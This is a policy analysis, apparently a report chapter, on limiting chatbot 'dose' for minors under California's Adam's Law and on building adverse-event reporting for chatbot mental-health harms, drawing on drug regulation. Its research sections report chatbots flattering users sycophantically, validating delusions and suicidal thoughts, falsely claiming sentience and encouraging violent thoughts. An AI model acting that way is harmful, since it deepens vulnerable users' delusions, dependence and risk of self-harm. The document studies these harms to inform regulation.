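The simplest unit of dose is minutes of use, which every chatbot company can record. Another is the number of sessions. Someone who opens an app 24 times a day for five minutes each time uses it for as long as someone who has one two-hour conversation, but the short visits look more like compulsive checking, and the long conversation is more likely to keep a person up at night. A third is the intensity of the chatbot's behaviour, such as how much it flatters its user or professes love.

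A crude measure of a day's exposure would combine all three. If a user has n sessions, and session i lasts tᵢ minutes at intensity kᵢ, then the total is

D = k₁t₁ + k₂t₂ + … + kₙtₙ

A time limit restricts how long people use a chatbot but not how intense each minute is. It resembles a rule that a patient may take two tablets a day when nobody has checked their strength. A company could comply with the limit and make each minute more intense. But intensity is harder to regulate because its effect can peak at a moderate level, as it did in Kirk and colleagues' trial. Some gambling regulators limit intensity directly by capping the stake on each bet.

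### Adam's Law

California set the most detailed dose limits for chatbots so far in SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. The law is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, who died at 16. The state Senate passed it 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the Senate's *A Victory for Children*.

The law keeps the definition of a companion chatbot from California's earlier law, so it probably covers some general-purpose chatbots too, as Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, point out. A company must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), sets four defaults for users under 18:

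- a limit of one hour on a single continuous session
- a limit of two hours a day across all the companion chatbots that the company controls
- no push notifications
- no persistent memory, meaning that the chatbot can't use earlier conversations in later ones

Only a parent can change these settings, through an account linked to the child's. A parent who thinks two hours is too little can raise the limit. If no parent has linked an account, the defaults stay in place, so the limits are strictest for children whose parents are absent or don't know about the chatbot.

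The two-hour limit restricts time spent, and the ban on notifications should reduce the number of sessions. The one-hour limit applies to a continuous session, which the law doesn't define, so a child might be able to start a second hour after a five-minute break.

California's law also limits intensity. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from simulating romantic interest in a child, claiming to have emotions or a special understanding of the child, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or discouraging the child from taking breaks. The chatbot may not use "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". This is still vague, but it lets a chatbot congratulate a pupil on a good essay, which New York's ban may not allow because it doesn't define flattery. California also lets a chatbot diagnose or treat a child if the FDA regulates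 the chatbot as a medical device. New York's law has no such exemption.

The default on memory is less strict for 16- and 17-year-olds. A company can give them persistent memory without asking a parent if it has effective safeguards, such as controls that stop the chatbot from returning to earlier conversations on risky topics. The definition of persistent memory also excludes information needed to keep a child safe.

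#### Assessments, audits and penalties

Before a company releases a new or substantially modified chatbot, it must assess the risks to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The assessment covers physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, intrusions on privacy and unlawful discrimination. Requiring a new assessment for each major update suits software better than a single approval would. But the company assesses its own product and doesn't need a regulator's permission to release it.

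Outside auditors provide a later check. The first audit is due by 1 January 2029, or before release for a chatbot launched after that date. Further audits follow every two years and before any major update that the company rates as riskier for children in its own assessment. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The attorney general receives a summary of each audit and can request the full report for cause, but that report stays confidential.

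Each company must provide a way for outsiders to report incidents that put children at risk, and the attorney general must open a separate channel for complaints by 1 January 2028. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. If a company negligently let 10,000 children exceed the time limit, the penalty could reach $50 million. Families can sue over actual harm from certain violations, including breaches of the default settings, but a claim for emotional harm requires serious distress.

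Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027. California's earlier law requires companies to remind children to take breaks, and Adam's Law repeals that requirement without delaying the repeal until July. California may therefore have neither the old reminders nor the new limits for the first half of 2027.

#### Supporters and opponents

*California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the chatbot law had broader support than the social media restrictions Newsom signed the same day. Newsom had vetoed a stricter chatbot bill in 2025, saying it could amount to a ban for minors. Common Sense Media and OpenAI then proposed a ballot measure, but dropped it after child safety groups objected to OpenAI's part in writing it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's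 *Companion chatbots* (2026) lists Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Los Angeles school district among the supporters of the bill that became Adam's Law.

Some child advocates thought the bill too weak. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) records the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego among the opponents in April. By July the institute was offering to support the bill if legislators added elements of New York's bill. The final text prohibits simulated romance and encouragement of emotional reliance, neither of which the June version mentioned.

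Business groups opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) welcomed the idea of giving children access with protections, but argued that companies can't predict what would cause severe emotional harm to a "reasonable child", because children's reactions vary so much with age and temperament. It also doubted that any auditing firm could judge this. Legislators later replaced annual audits with audits every two years and removed punitive damages.

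TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, made the best objection to the time limits themselves, which is that a limit designed for companionship also applies to a general assistant that a 17-year-old uses for schoolwork. TechNet added that fixed limits undercut the risk assessments, which are supposed to match each product's protections to its risks. The parental override partly answers this objection, but only for teenagers whose parents use it.

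OpenAI came out in favour of the bill three days before the final vote. In its letter, *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), the company praises the age checks, audits and parental tools, but doesn't list the default hour limits among the provisions it supports. It also defends memory, saying it helps ChatGPT teach teenagers and recognise worrying patterns over time. According to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, OpenAI's Altman tried to speak to Newsom about the legislation in the same week, and late amendments narrowed the circumstances in which families can sue. It isn't clear whether Altman's approach influenced those changes.

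### Reminders instead of limits

Other rules leave users free to continue and only interrupt them.

| Rule | Users covered | When it applies | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 (2025) | Those the company knows are minors | Every three hours of continued use | A reminder to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human |
| New York (2025) | All ages | At the start, at most once a day, then every three hours | A notice that the user isn't talking to a human |
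| China (2026) | All ages | After two hours of continuous use | A reminder to take a break |
| Adam's Law (2026) | Under 18 | After one hour in a session or two in a day | The session ends, unless a parent has changed the limit |

Adam's Law repeals the reminder in California's SB-243 (ETO AGORA, *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*). New York's rule (New York State Senate, *Section 1702 Notifications*, 2025) has applied since 5 November 2025, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). The rule addresses deception more than dose, because the notice doesn't have to include how long the user has been talking.

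A three-hour threshold also misses most heavy use. Someone who talks to a companion for two hours and fifty minutes every evening would never see California's reminder. A reminder works best on people who have lost track of time, but attached users may already want to stop, as did most of the people who stayed on in De Freitas and colleagues' farewell experiment.

China combines its reminder with limits on intensity. Five government bodies issued the rules on 10 April 2026, and the rules came into force on 15 July. They cover services that imitate a human personality and way of communicating to sustain an emotional interaction, according to the Japanese translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the rules don't cover services without this kind of interaction, such as customer service.

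Just Security reports that the final text bars companies from "excessively catering to users" in ways that cause emotional dependence or damage real relationships. Companies can't offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and they need a parent's consent before providing other human-like services to a child under 14. They must also build a mode for minors with time limits and alerts to guardians. The rule against excessive catering protects adults too, whereas Adam's Law limits flattery only for children. But such a broad rule gives officials wide discretion, and an American court would probably find it too vague.

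### Does time predict harm?

A time limit makes sense if spending longer with a chatbot causes more harm. In two 2025 studies, researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab found that people who spent longer with a chatbot came to more harm, but they couldn't establish that the extra time caused it.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic, making nine groups. Participants answered questions about loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

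People who used the chatbot more each day ended the trial lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, whichever group they were in. The voice versions at first seemed better than text at reducing loneliness and dependence, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations were linked to slightly more loneliness but less dependence than freely chosen ones. Among heavy users, impersonal conversations were linked to more dependence, which counts against the assumption that only intimate talk is risky.

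In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary use by surveying more than 4,000 users and scanning more than three million conversations for signs of emotional involvement, using software so that researchers didn't have to read them. Most conversations contained few such signs, and a small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of them. Very heavy users reported more signs of dependence. The paper also draws on the four-week trial, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

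The trial randomly assigned the voice and the topic, but participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Suppose that lonely people chat for 60 minutes a day and everyone else for 20, and that chatting has no effect on loneliness. A survey would still show that heavy users are lonelier, but a 30-minute limit would not make anyone less lonely. Heavy use can also be both a symptom and a cause of loneliness, if a lonely person turns to a chatbot, then sees friends less and becomes lonelier.

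Neither study supports a particular number of hours. Participants in the trial used ChatGPT for a little over five minutes a day on average, so the trial provides almost no evidence about the difference between one hour and three. Character.AI also chose two hours a day as its starting limit in late 2025, while it phased out open-ended chats for teenagers, but choosing the same number isn't evidence of a threshold. The two-hour limit is best regarded as legislators' guess at what is reasonable.

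California's limits could produce better evidence. Once they begin in July 2027, researchers could compare changes in sleep, distress and chatbot use among Californian teenagers with changes among teenagers in states without a limit. Ideally, researchers would start collecting data before then. The comparison would be imperfect because the law changes notifications, memory and flattery at the same time as hours of use.

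### Time limits on video games

Two countries have already tried to limit how long children play online games. In November 2011 South Korea barred children under 16 from playing them between midnight and 6 a.m. *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use, Internet Addiction, and Sleeping Hours in Korean Adolescents* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2018) used national surveys from 2011 to 2015 to compare teenagers covered by the ban with older ones. Internet use fell slightly at first and then rose again, and the paper concluded that the effect was too small to matter in practice.

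Children easily evaded the ban by signing up with their parents' identity numbers or playing on foreign servers, and it didn't cover phone games, which were becoming the most popular kind. The ban also restricted people it wasn't aimed at. In 2021 Korean players had to be adults to play *Minecraft*, because Microsoft had no separate system for locking out children at night. The government ended the ban in January 2022 and kept a voluntary scheme in which families can ask game companies to set limits.

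In 2019 China limited minors to 90 minutes of online games on most days and three hours on public holidays. In 2021 it allowed them only the hour from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and holidays. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) examined about seven billion hours of play from before and after the 2019 rule. It found that an account was 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play in a given week after the rule as before it. But the data didn't distinguish children from adults, so a fall in heavy play among children could have gone unnoticed.

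Figures for the 2021 rule look far better. Tencent, China's largest games company, reported that minors' share of playing time on its games in China fell from 6.4% in September 2020 to 0.7% a year later. A child who plays on a grandparent's account appears as an adult in these figures, so some of the fall may reflect children who borrowed an account rather than stopped playing. Tencent uses face scans to catch some of the borrowers. The fall is large enough that strict enforcement probably did reduce play, but that enforcement relies on surveillance that many democracies wouldn't accept.

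Adam's Law is less strict than either country's rules because parents can change the limits. A teenager with a good reason to continue can ask a parent to raise the limit, which removes one motive for evading it. This doesn't help a teenager who is hiding the conversations from their parents.

### Homework and a crisis

Suppose two 16-year-olds, Maya and Dan, use the same general-purpose chatbot under California's default settings, and neither has linked a parent's account. If Maya spends two hours revising for a chemistry exam the next morning, and Dan spends two hours talking about suicidal thoughts he has shared with nobody else, the law requires the company to stop both of them.

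Maya loses her tutor on the evening she most needs it. She can easily replace it, because the daily limit covers only one company's chatbots. With accounts at three companies, she can have six hours, though she has to explain her question again when she switches. The limit inconveniences her and does her little good, unless the impersonal heavy use that Fang and colleagues linked to dependence turns out to be harmful in itself.

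The effect on Dan depends on what the chatbot has been telling him. If it has been validating his suicidal thoughts, as Adam Raine's parents allege ChatGPT did with their son over several months, any interruption is welcome. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a lawsuit about a 23-year-old in Texas who talked to ChatGPT for four hours before his death. A one-hour limit would have interrupted that conversation, but California's doesn't apply to adults. Even for teenagers, it doesn't restrict what the chatbot says before the hour is up.

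If the chatbot has been keeping Dan calm, the limit takes away the only listener he has, possibly late at night. The law's crisis rules apply however long he has been talking. The company must refer him to a crisis service, and if it finds a credible and imminent threat, it must notify a linked parent, which Dan doesn't have, or connect him easily to a helpline. But the time limit has no exception for a crisis, and the law doesn't specify what a child should see when the two hours are up. Legislators should add an exception that keeps the conversation open until the child has reached a person.

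Dan can switch companies too, and this is more dangerous for him than for Maya. The second chatbot won't have access to what he told the first, so it may take longer to detect that he is at risk. Each company would see at most two hours of use rather than the whole evening. He might also end up on a small foreign app that doesn't comply with the law.

Drug regulators know this problem as doctor shopping, in which a patient collects prescriptions from several doctors. American states respond with prescription monitoring programmes, databases that show doctors and pharmacists which controlled drugs a patient has already received. A similar database of teenagers' chatbot use would be a serious invasion of privacy. A phone could instead add up the time across all chatbot apps without sending the total anywhere, much as parental controls already do for other apps. This would miss use on school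 laptops and borrowed phones, but it would roughly enforce a two-hour limit on total use.

A limit on intensity would serve Maya better. After two hours, the chatbot could drop its personal manner but keep answering her chemistry questions. The company would not have to judge which conversations count as homework. This limit would suit Dan poorly, since he might take the sudden coldness as rejection, so the exception for a crisis would still be necessary.

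## Reporting adverse events after release

Trials and dose limits will not prevent every harm, so drug regulators also rely on reports of adverse events after a medicine goes on sale. The US and the UK have no comparable system for general-purpose chatbots. Most of what researchers know about chatbot harms comes from support groups, news stories and figures that companies chose to publish.

### How drug regulators collect reports

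The federal regulation *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* (eCFR) requires American drug companies to review every case they hear about from any source, including foreign sales and scientific papers. The 15-day deadline mentioned earlier applies only to cases that are both serious and unexpected. Death, a hospital stay and lasting disability all count as serious, and becoming dependent on the drug can too. An event is unexpected if the label doesn't mention it or mentions only a milder form. Companies report other cases every three months for the first three years after approval, then once a year. If a company doesn't report, the FDA can withdraw the drug's approval.

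The reports go into the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which replaced an older database in March 2026. The older one held about 24 million reports dating back to 1969, according to an FDA presentation. The FDA is using the new system to combine separate databases for drugs, vaccines, devices, tobacco, food and cosmetics. The launch didn't change what companies have to submit, according to *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

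Anyone can report to the UK's Yellow Card scheme, including health professionals, patients and carers. The MHRA's *The Yellow Card scheme* asks for reports of every serious suspected reaction to an established medicine, even if the reaction is well known. For newer medicines, which carry a black triangle on the leaflet, it asks for mild reactions too. Reporters need only suspect that the medicine caused the reaction. Reporting is voluntary for the public, but the UK doctors' regulator, the GMC, makes it a duty for doctors in *Good practice in proposing, prescribing, providing and managing medicines and devices*. Companies have 15 days to report serious reactions, as in the US.

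The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), an international standard, requires a valid report to include at least a harmful event, a suspected medicine, an identifiable patient and an identifiable person making the report. On a Yellow Card, the patient's age, sex or initials are enough to count as identifiable, without a name, according to YCC Scotland's *HCP Yellow Card Scheme ADR crib sheet* (2020). The American report has many more fields, including the dose, the dates of treatment, other medicines and the lot number, which helps investigators trace a bad batch.

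### Judging cause in a single case

A company can report a harmful event without admitting that its drug caused it. Assessors first check whether the event began after the patient took the drug, and whether another illness or medicine could explain it. The American report also records whether the event eased when the patient stopped the drug (a dechallenge) and whether it came back when the patient took it again (a rechallenge). If a rash disappears when a patient stops an antibiotic and returns with the next course, the antibiotic is probably the cause.

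Chatbot cases are usually less clear. *"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre et al., 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. Her delusions cleared up after hospital treatment but returned three months later. She had used chatbots heavily before both episodes, but she had also been taking a prescription stimulant and was short of sleep before the first, and had stopped her antipsychotic medicine before the second. The chatbot is therefore one of several possible causes, although her chat logs show that it encouraged the belief.

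### From reports to a signal

Regulators look for patterns across many reports by comparing products. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which is the share of one product's reports that mention a particular harm, divided by the same share for all other products.

Suppose a regulator has 300 reports about an invented product, Chatbot A, and 30 of them describe delusions. It also has 1,800 reports about all other chatbots, and 60 of those describe delusions. Then

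PRR = (30 / 300) / (60 / 1,800) = 10% / 3.3% = 3

Delusions make up three times as large a share of the reports about chatbot A as of the reports about the other chatbots. That would count as a signal under a common rule of thumb, which requires a ratio of at least 2, at least three cases, and a result that is unlikely to be due to chance.

But suppose that a newspaper had published a story about a user of Chatbot A who became delusional, and that the story had tripled the number of delusion reports about A from 10 to 30. Without the story, A would have had 10 delusion reports out of 280:

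PRR = (10 / 280) / (60 / 1,800) = 3.6% / 3.3% ≈ 1.1

The signal disappears, although the health of A's users hasn't changed. Pharmacologists call this effect stimulated reporting, and the FDA's presentation lists media attention and lawsuits among its causes. A regulator can partly correct for it by calculating the ratio from reports that arrived before the story.

The ratio can also miss a real problem. If A's users sent in another 600 complaints about outages, delusions would make up only 30 of its 900 reports, and the ratio would drop to 1. The ratio would also be about 1 for every chatbot if they all caused delusions equally often. To detect a harm that all chatbots share, a regulator would have to compare their users with people who don't use chatbots.

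When the FDA finds a possible signal, it adds the drug to a public list that it updates every quarter. The FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* explains that listing a drug doesn't mean the agency has found a causal link. After investigating, the FDA may clear the drug, ask for more data, or take stronger steps such as new warnings or withdrawal.

### Under-reporting

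Most side effects never reach a regulator. In a 2006 review of 37 studies, Hazell and Shakir found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported, and 85% for specific serious reactions. At the 94% rate, 30 reports represent about 500 cases. But the rate varied widely between studies, and across the middle half of them, 30 reports could represent anything from about 170 to 1,500 cases. The FDA therefore warns that nobody can use reports alone to work out how often a side effect occurs. Under-reporting distorts the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) less, because the ratio stays the same if people under-report every product and every harm to the same extent.

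Chatbot harms are probably under-reported even more than drug harms. In *Digital Mental Health Technology*, Humphreys, Gill and Ahmad (2025) studied 200 people for the MHRA, including users of mental health apps, teenagers and professionals. Few users had heard of the Yellow Card scheme. Most said they wouldn't report harm from an app, because they wouldn't know how, expected it to make no difference, or would find it too hard while they were struggling. Delusions are another obstacle, because someone who believes a chatbot has revealed their mission in life is unlikely to report this as a side effect. A reporting system would therefore depend heavily on relatives.

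### Cases that would have happened anyway

With a product that hundreds of millions of people use, many users will become ill for unrelated reasons. Jongsma and colleagues pooled studies from many countries in a 2019 meta-analysis and found about 26.6 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 people each year. ChatGPT has about 900 million weekly users. If they become ill at the same rate, the number of new cases among them each year is

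900,000,000 × 26.6 / 100,000 ≈ 239,000

That is about 4,600 a week, even if ChatGPT has no effect on anyone's mental health. The same problem applies to heavy users. If 1% of users, or nine million people, talk to ChatGPT for hours every day, about 2,400 of them would develop psychosis each year anyway. A few hundred reports of psychosis among heavy users would therefore be unsurprising even if chatbots were harmless. These figures are rough, because psychosis most often begins in early adulthood and the rate among ChatGPT's users may differ from the average.

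If ChatGPT raised the rate of psychosis by 5%, it would cause about 12,000 extra cases a year, but psychiatrists would be unlikely to notice the increase among their own patients.

Better comparisons could separate harm from coincidence. Vaccine researchers often compare the weeks after a person's injection with other weeks in the same person's life. A similar study could check whether psychosis begins more often after weeks of heavy chatbot use than after other weeks. However, people in the early stages of psychosis may sleep less and talk to a chatbot all night, so the illness could be causing the heavy use. Researchers could avoid this problem by comparing users to whom the company had randomly assigned different versions of a chatbot.

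### Accounts from users and their families

Psychiatric Times (2025) published a collection of reported chatbot harms and acknowledged that nobody was monitoring such harms systematically. Several research teams have since studied cases in more detail.

The Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe that a chatbot harmed them or someone close to them, collects accounts through an online form. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts from August 2025 to February 2026. Users wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners and others wrote 90. Clinicians who read the accounts judged that 102 clearly described delusions, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. More than half of the 185 mentioned isolation, a third mentioned the breakdown of a relationship, and four described a suicide.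 Only 6% mentioned an earlier diagnosis of a psychotic disorder, but people may have left one out or not known of it.

Morrin and colleagues present the results as a preliminary signal, because the contributors chose to report harm and nobody verified their accounts. The raters also agreed only moderately on whether an account described delusions, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The form may have influenced some results. The most common theme among the delusions was that the AI was conscious, and the version for relatives includes a direct question about that. Most of the harms with a known date began in mid-2025, around the time of an update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively sycophantic. The relatives' form includes a question about which company's chatbot the person used, but none about the model version, so these accounts can't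 establish whether the update was responsible.

Chat logs provide evidence that users can't supply from memory. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, a total of 391,562 messages. The Stanford-led team defined 28 categories of message and used a language model to label the logs. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21.2% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases.

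The logs show what the chatbots wrote, but they don't prove that it made anyone ill. The team left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions and had no comparison group of people who use chatbots heavily without harm, and chatbots may flatter those people just as often. Messages about romance or the chatbot's sentience were more common in long conversations, which could mean that such talk keeps people chatting, or that people reach those subjects only after chatting for a long time.

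News stories are the least representative source. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (2026) reviews 71 articles about 36 cases. Among the 61 articles with a clear outcome, 35 described a suicide, and only one relied mainly on police or medical records. Only four of the 71 mentioned any alternative explanation. These figures count articles, so a death covered in several articles counts more than once. Nearly all the articles with information on legal action mentioned a lawsuit, which suggests that reporters tend to learn of cases that reach court.

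The sources also overlap. Moore and colleagues found some of their participants through the Human Line Project and others through journalists, so the same person could appear in the chat logs, the 185 accounts and the news. A regulator that added the three together might count some people three times. Drug databases contain duplicates too, but regulators can look for matching patients and dates. This is difficult for researchers who receive anonymous accounts.

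Health records avoid some of these problems. Reiter's *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* describes a Danish study of psychiatric notes from September 2022 to June 2025. The study identified 38 patients, less than 0.1% of the service's total, whose chatbot use appeared to have harmed them, for example by strengthening delusions or mania. The patients hadn't volunteered for a study of harm, and the researchers knew the total number of patients. But most psychiatrists weren't routinely asking about chatbots, so the true number harmed is probably higher.

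### Incident counts and OpenAI's figures

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a database of AI incidents compiled from news reports. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched it for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, a nearly tenfold increase, but after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, only one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

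Mengesha and colleagues estimated that Americans sought support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm in about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The number of these conversations with a harmful or inadequate response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share fell from 60% to about 33%.

The direction of this change is more credible than the totals. The estimate assumes that every chatbot performs like ChatGPT. It also uses OpenAI's results on deliberately challenging conversations, in which models probably do worse than usual. The team calculated only a 59% chance that use rose while the risk per conversation fell.

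Much of the estimate depends on figures that OpenAI published in October 2025. The company estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed signs of suicidal planning, and 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. If these percentages still hold, 900 million weekly users would include about 630,000 in the first group and 1.35 million in each of the others. Nobody outside the company can check whether the percentages have changed. As of May 2026, Google had not published the share of Gemini users who have conversations about suicide or self-harm, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

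OpenAI's figure of 630,000 is far higher than the 4,600 new cases of psychosis that would occur each week by chance, but it includes people who have been ill for years, people with mania, and people whom its software flagged by mistake. A company could make such a figure much more useful by publishing it every month for each model version. A jump after an update would then be a signal, even if the absolute number remained uncertain.

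### What companies must report now

Three American laws require some AI companies to report on safety. The table compares them with the federal rule for drugs.

| Rule | Who must report | What they report | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal drug rule | Drug companies | Every serious and unexpected event in a patient, whether or not the drug caused it | Within 15 days |
| California, SB 243 | Companies that run companion chatbots | How often they referred users to a crisis service, and their procedures for dealing with suicidal thoughts | Once a year, from July 2027 |
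| California, SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful AI models | Catastrophic harm, dangerous loss of control and some security breaches | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of such models with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Similar incidents | Within 72 hours, from January 2027 |

Only SB 243 deals with mental health, and its annual count of referrals will be hard to interpret. A company with more referrals than last year may have more users, more users in distress or better software for detecting distress. A company whose chatbot never detects suicidal users would report zero, which could look like a good result. The count also leaves out delusions, mania, eating disorders and dependence, and the law doesn't require a report when a user dies.

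SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover much larger disasters. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve specific dangers, such as help with making a biological weapon. If a chatbot contributed to 100 suicides in different homes over a year, its developer would probably not have to report any of them. Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither law requires companies to publish their incident reports.

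The EU's AI Act comes closer to the drug rule, because its definition of a serious incident includes a death or serious harm to someone's health. But its reporting requirement applies only to high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models. Reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them. In California, Adam's Law will add ways for the public to report incidents, but only incidents that put children at risk.

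In Britain, makers of mental health software that counts as a medical device must report serious incidents to the MHRA, which strengthened these rules in June 2025. The MHRA's *Report on Adverse Event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies (DMHTs)* (2025) gives the example of a therapy chatbot that enables suicidal thoughts or delusions. The rules wouldn't cover the same response from a general-purpose chatbot, because its maker doesn't sell it as a treatment. Yet Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* reports that 66% of UK survey respondents who had used chatbots for this purpose used general-purpose ones.

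### Extending the Yellow Card scheme

Au Yeung and colleagues propose adapting the Yellow Card scheme to record mental health harms from AI. Doctors would detect cases, researchers and developers would use the reports to find and fix the cause, and regulators would check that the fix had worked. According to the MHRA's *Digital mental health technology*, the scheme already accepts reports about software that is a medical device, and the MHRA has edited its website to make this clearer. Extending the scheme to ChatGPT would be a bigger step. A user who is upset by a chatbot can't be expected to know whether it is legally a medical device, so the simplest rule would be to accept reports about any chatbot. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* supports a broad rule, concluding that policymakers gain little by separating companion chatbots from general-purpose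 ones that people use for companionship.

E-cigarettes are a good precedent. The MHRA collects Yellow Card reports about nicotine e-cigarettes, which adults can buy for pleasure without any medical claim from the maker. A government could therefore monitor chatbots in the same way without classifying them as medicines.

The main objection is that the MHRA has no power over most chatbots. It could collect thousands of reports about a product and be unable to order a warning or a fix, which would disappoint the people who reported. Legislators would need to give the agency such powers or require it to pass signals to a regulator that has them. The MHRA also has trouble getting enough reports about medicines. In *Yellow Card*, the agency appeals to the public and health professionals to help reverse a decline in reporting.

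Putting the form inside the chatbot would help. Participants in Humphreys and colleagues' study suggested that apps could check in with users from time to time and direct anyone with a bad experience to the Yellow Card scheme. They also wanted one channel for good and bad feedback. Reports of benefit would help a regulator judge whether a restriction would do more harm than good. But many minor complaints could hide a safety signal, as the outage complaints did for Chatbot A, so the regulator should count health reports separately.

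Doctors also need a reminder to ask about chatbots, and Au Yeung and colleagues suggest that psychiatrists take a "technological history" from new patients, much as they ask about alcohol and drugs. They would ask which chatbots the patient uses, for how long and whether at night, whether the patient has named the chatbot or thinks it is sentient, and how the patient reacts to going without it. The answers would be more consistent than accounts on a website and would show how many patients use chatbots heavily without apparent harm.

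### A minimum report for chatbots

The four requirements for a valid drug report would work for chatbots too, but because models change so often, a report should also identify the version. A useful report would contain at least the following:

| Information | Nearest equivalent for a drug | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| What happened, when, and how it turned out | Adverse event and outcome | User, relative or doctor |
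| Model version on the relevant dates | Lot number | The app |
| Settings, such as memory, voice, persona and the user's own instructions | Form of the drug and how the patient took it | The app |
| Hours and times of use over the previous month | Dose and dates | The app |
| An excerpt from the conversation | None | User |
| Earlier illness, medicines, drug use and lost sleep | Medical history and other medicines | User, relative or doctor |
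| What happened when the person stopped or resumed | Dechallenge and rechallenge | User, relative or doctor |

Few users know which model version they were talking to, so when a user presses a report button, the app should fill in the version, settings and hours of use and let the user check them. A relative who files a report usually can't get into the user's account, so they should have to give only the product and approximate dates. The regulator could then require the company to supply the rest.

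*Digital Adverse Events* proposes classifying cases by symptom, presumed mechanism, severity, the user's vulnerability and the features of the system. Common categories would make reports from different companies comparable. Investigators should assign the mechanism, though, because many families would choose "sycophancy" if a form listed it, whether or not it was the cause.

Companies should have 15 days to report any death, hospital admission or serious self-harm that they learn about from users, families, lawsuits or the press, whether or not they think the chatbot was responsible. Far more users show signs of distress, too many for companies to investigate. For these users, it would be enough to report monthly totals for each model version and the number of people who used that version.

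### Privacy, control of the logs and classifier error

Drug companies protect privacy by replacing a patient's name with a code, but removing a name from a chat log doesn't make it anonymous if the user has described their job, their divorce and their street. People may also stop confiding in a chatbot if they think a government agency might read what they write, and stopping could be dangerous for someone who has told nobody else about their suicidal thoughts.

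The excerpt should therefore be optional, and the user should choose it. A relative shouldn't be able to submit a living adult's conversations without that person's consent, except perhaps when the person is too ill to give it. But a short excerpt can mislead, since a family may pick the worst 20 lines out of 10,000 and a company may respond with only those in which its chatbot recommended a helpline. In serious cases, an independent investigator should be able to read the surrounding conversation under strict confidentiality. Companies would also have to preserve the log once they learned of a death, even if they normally delete old conversations.

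Chatbot companies have most of the evidence and good reasons to keep it to themselves. Reiter notes that they treat usage data and complaints as commercially sensitive. A drug company can't hide a case that a doctor has reported directly to the FDA, but often only the chatbot company can see what its product wrote. Two parts of the drug rule are worth copying: a company that fails to report can lose permission to sell its product, and a report isn't an admission of fault. Regulators also need a way to check the reports. Stanford's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support* recommends that developers report on their safety procedures and give outside auditors access to their models. To check monthly totals, the auditors would also need samples of conversations.

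They would need those samples because the software that counts troubled users makes mistakes. Suppose that 700 out of a million users show real signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. A classifier that detects 90% of them will find 630. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it will add about 1,000 people, so most of its flags will be false alarms.

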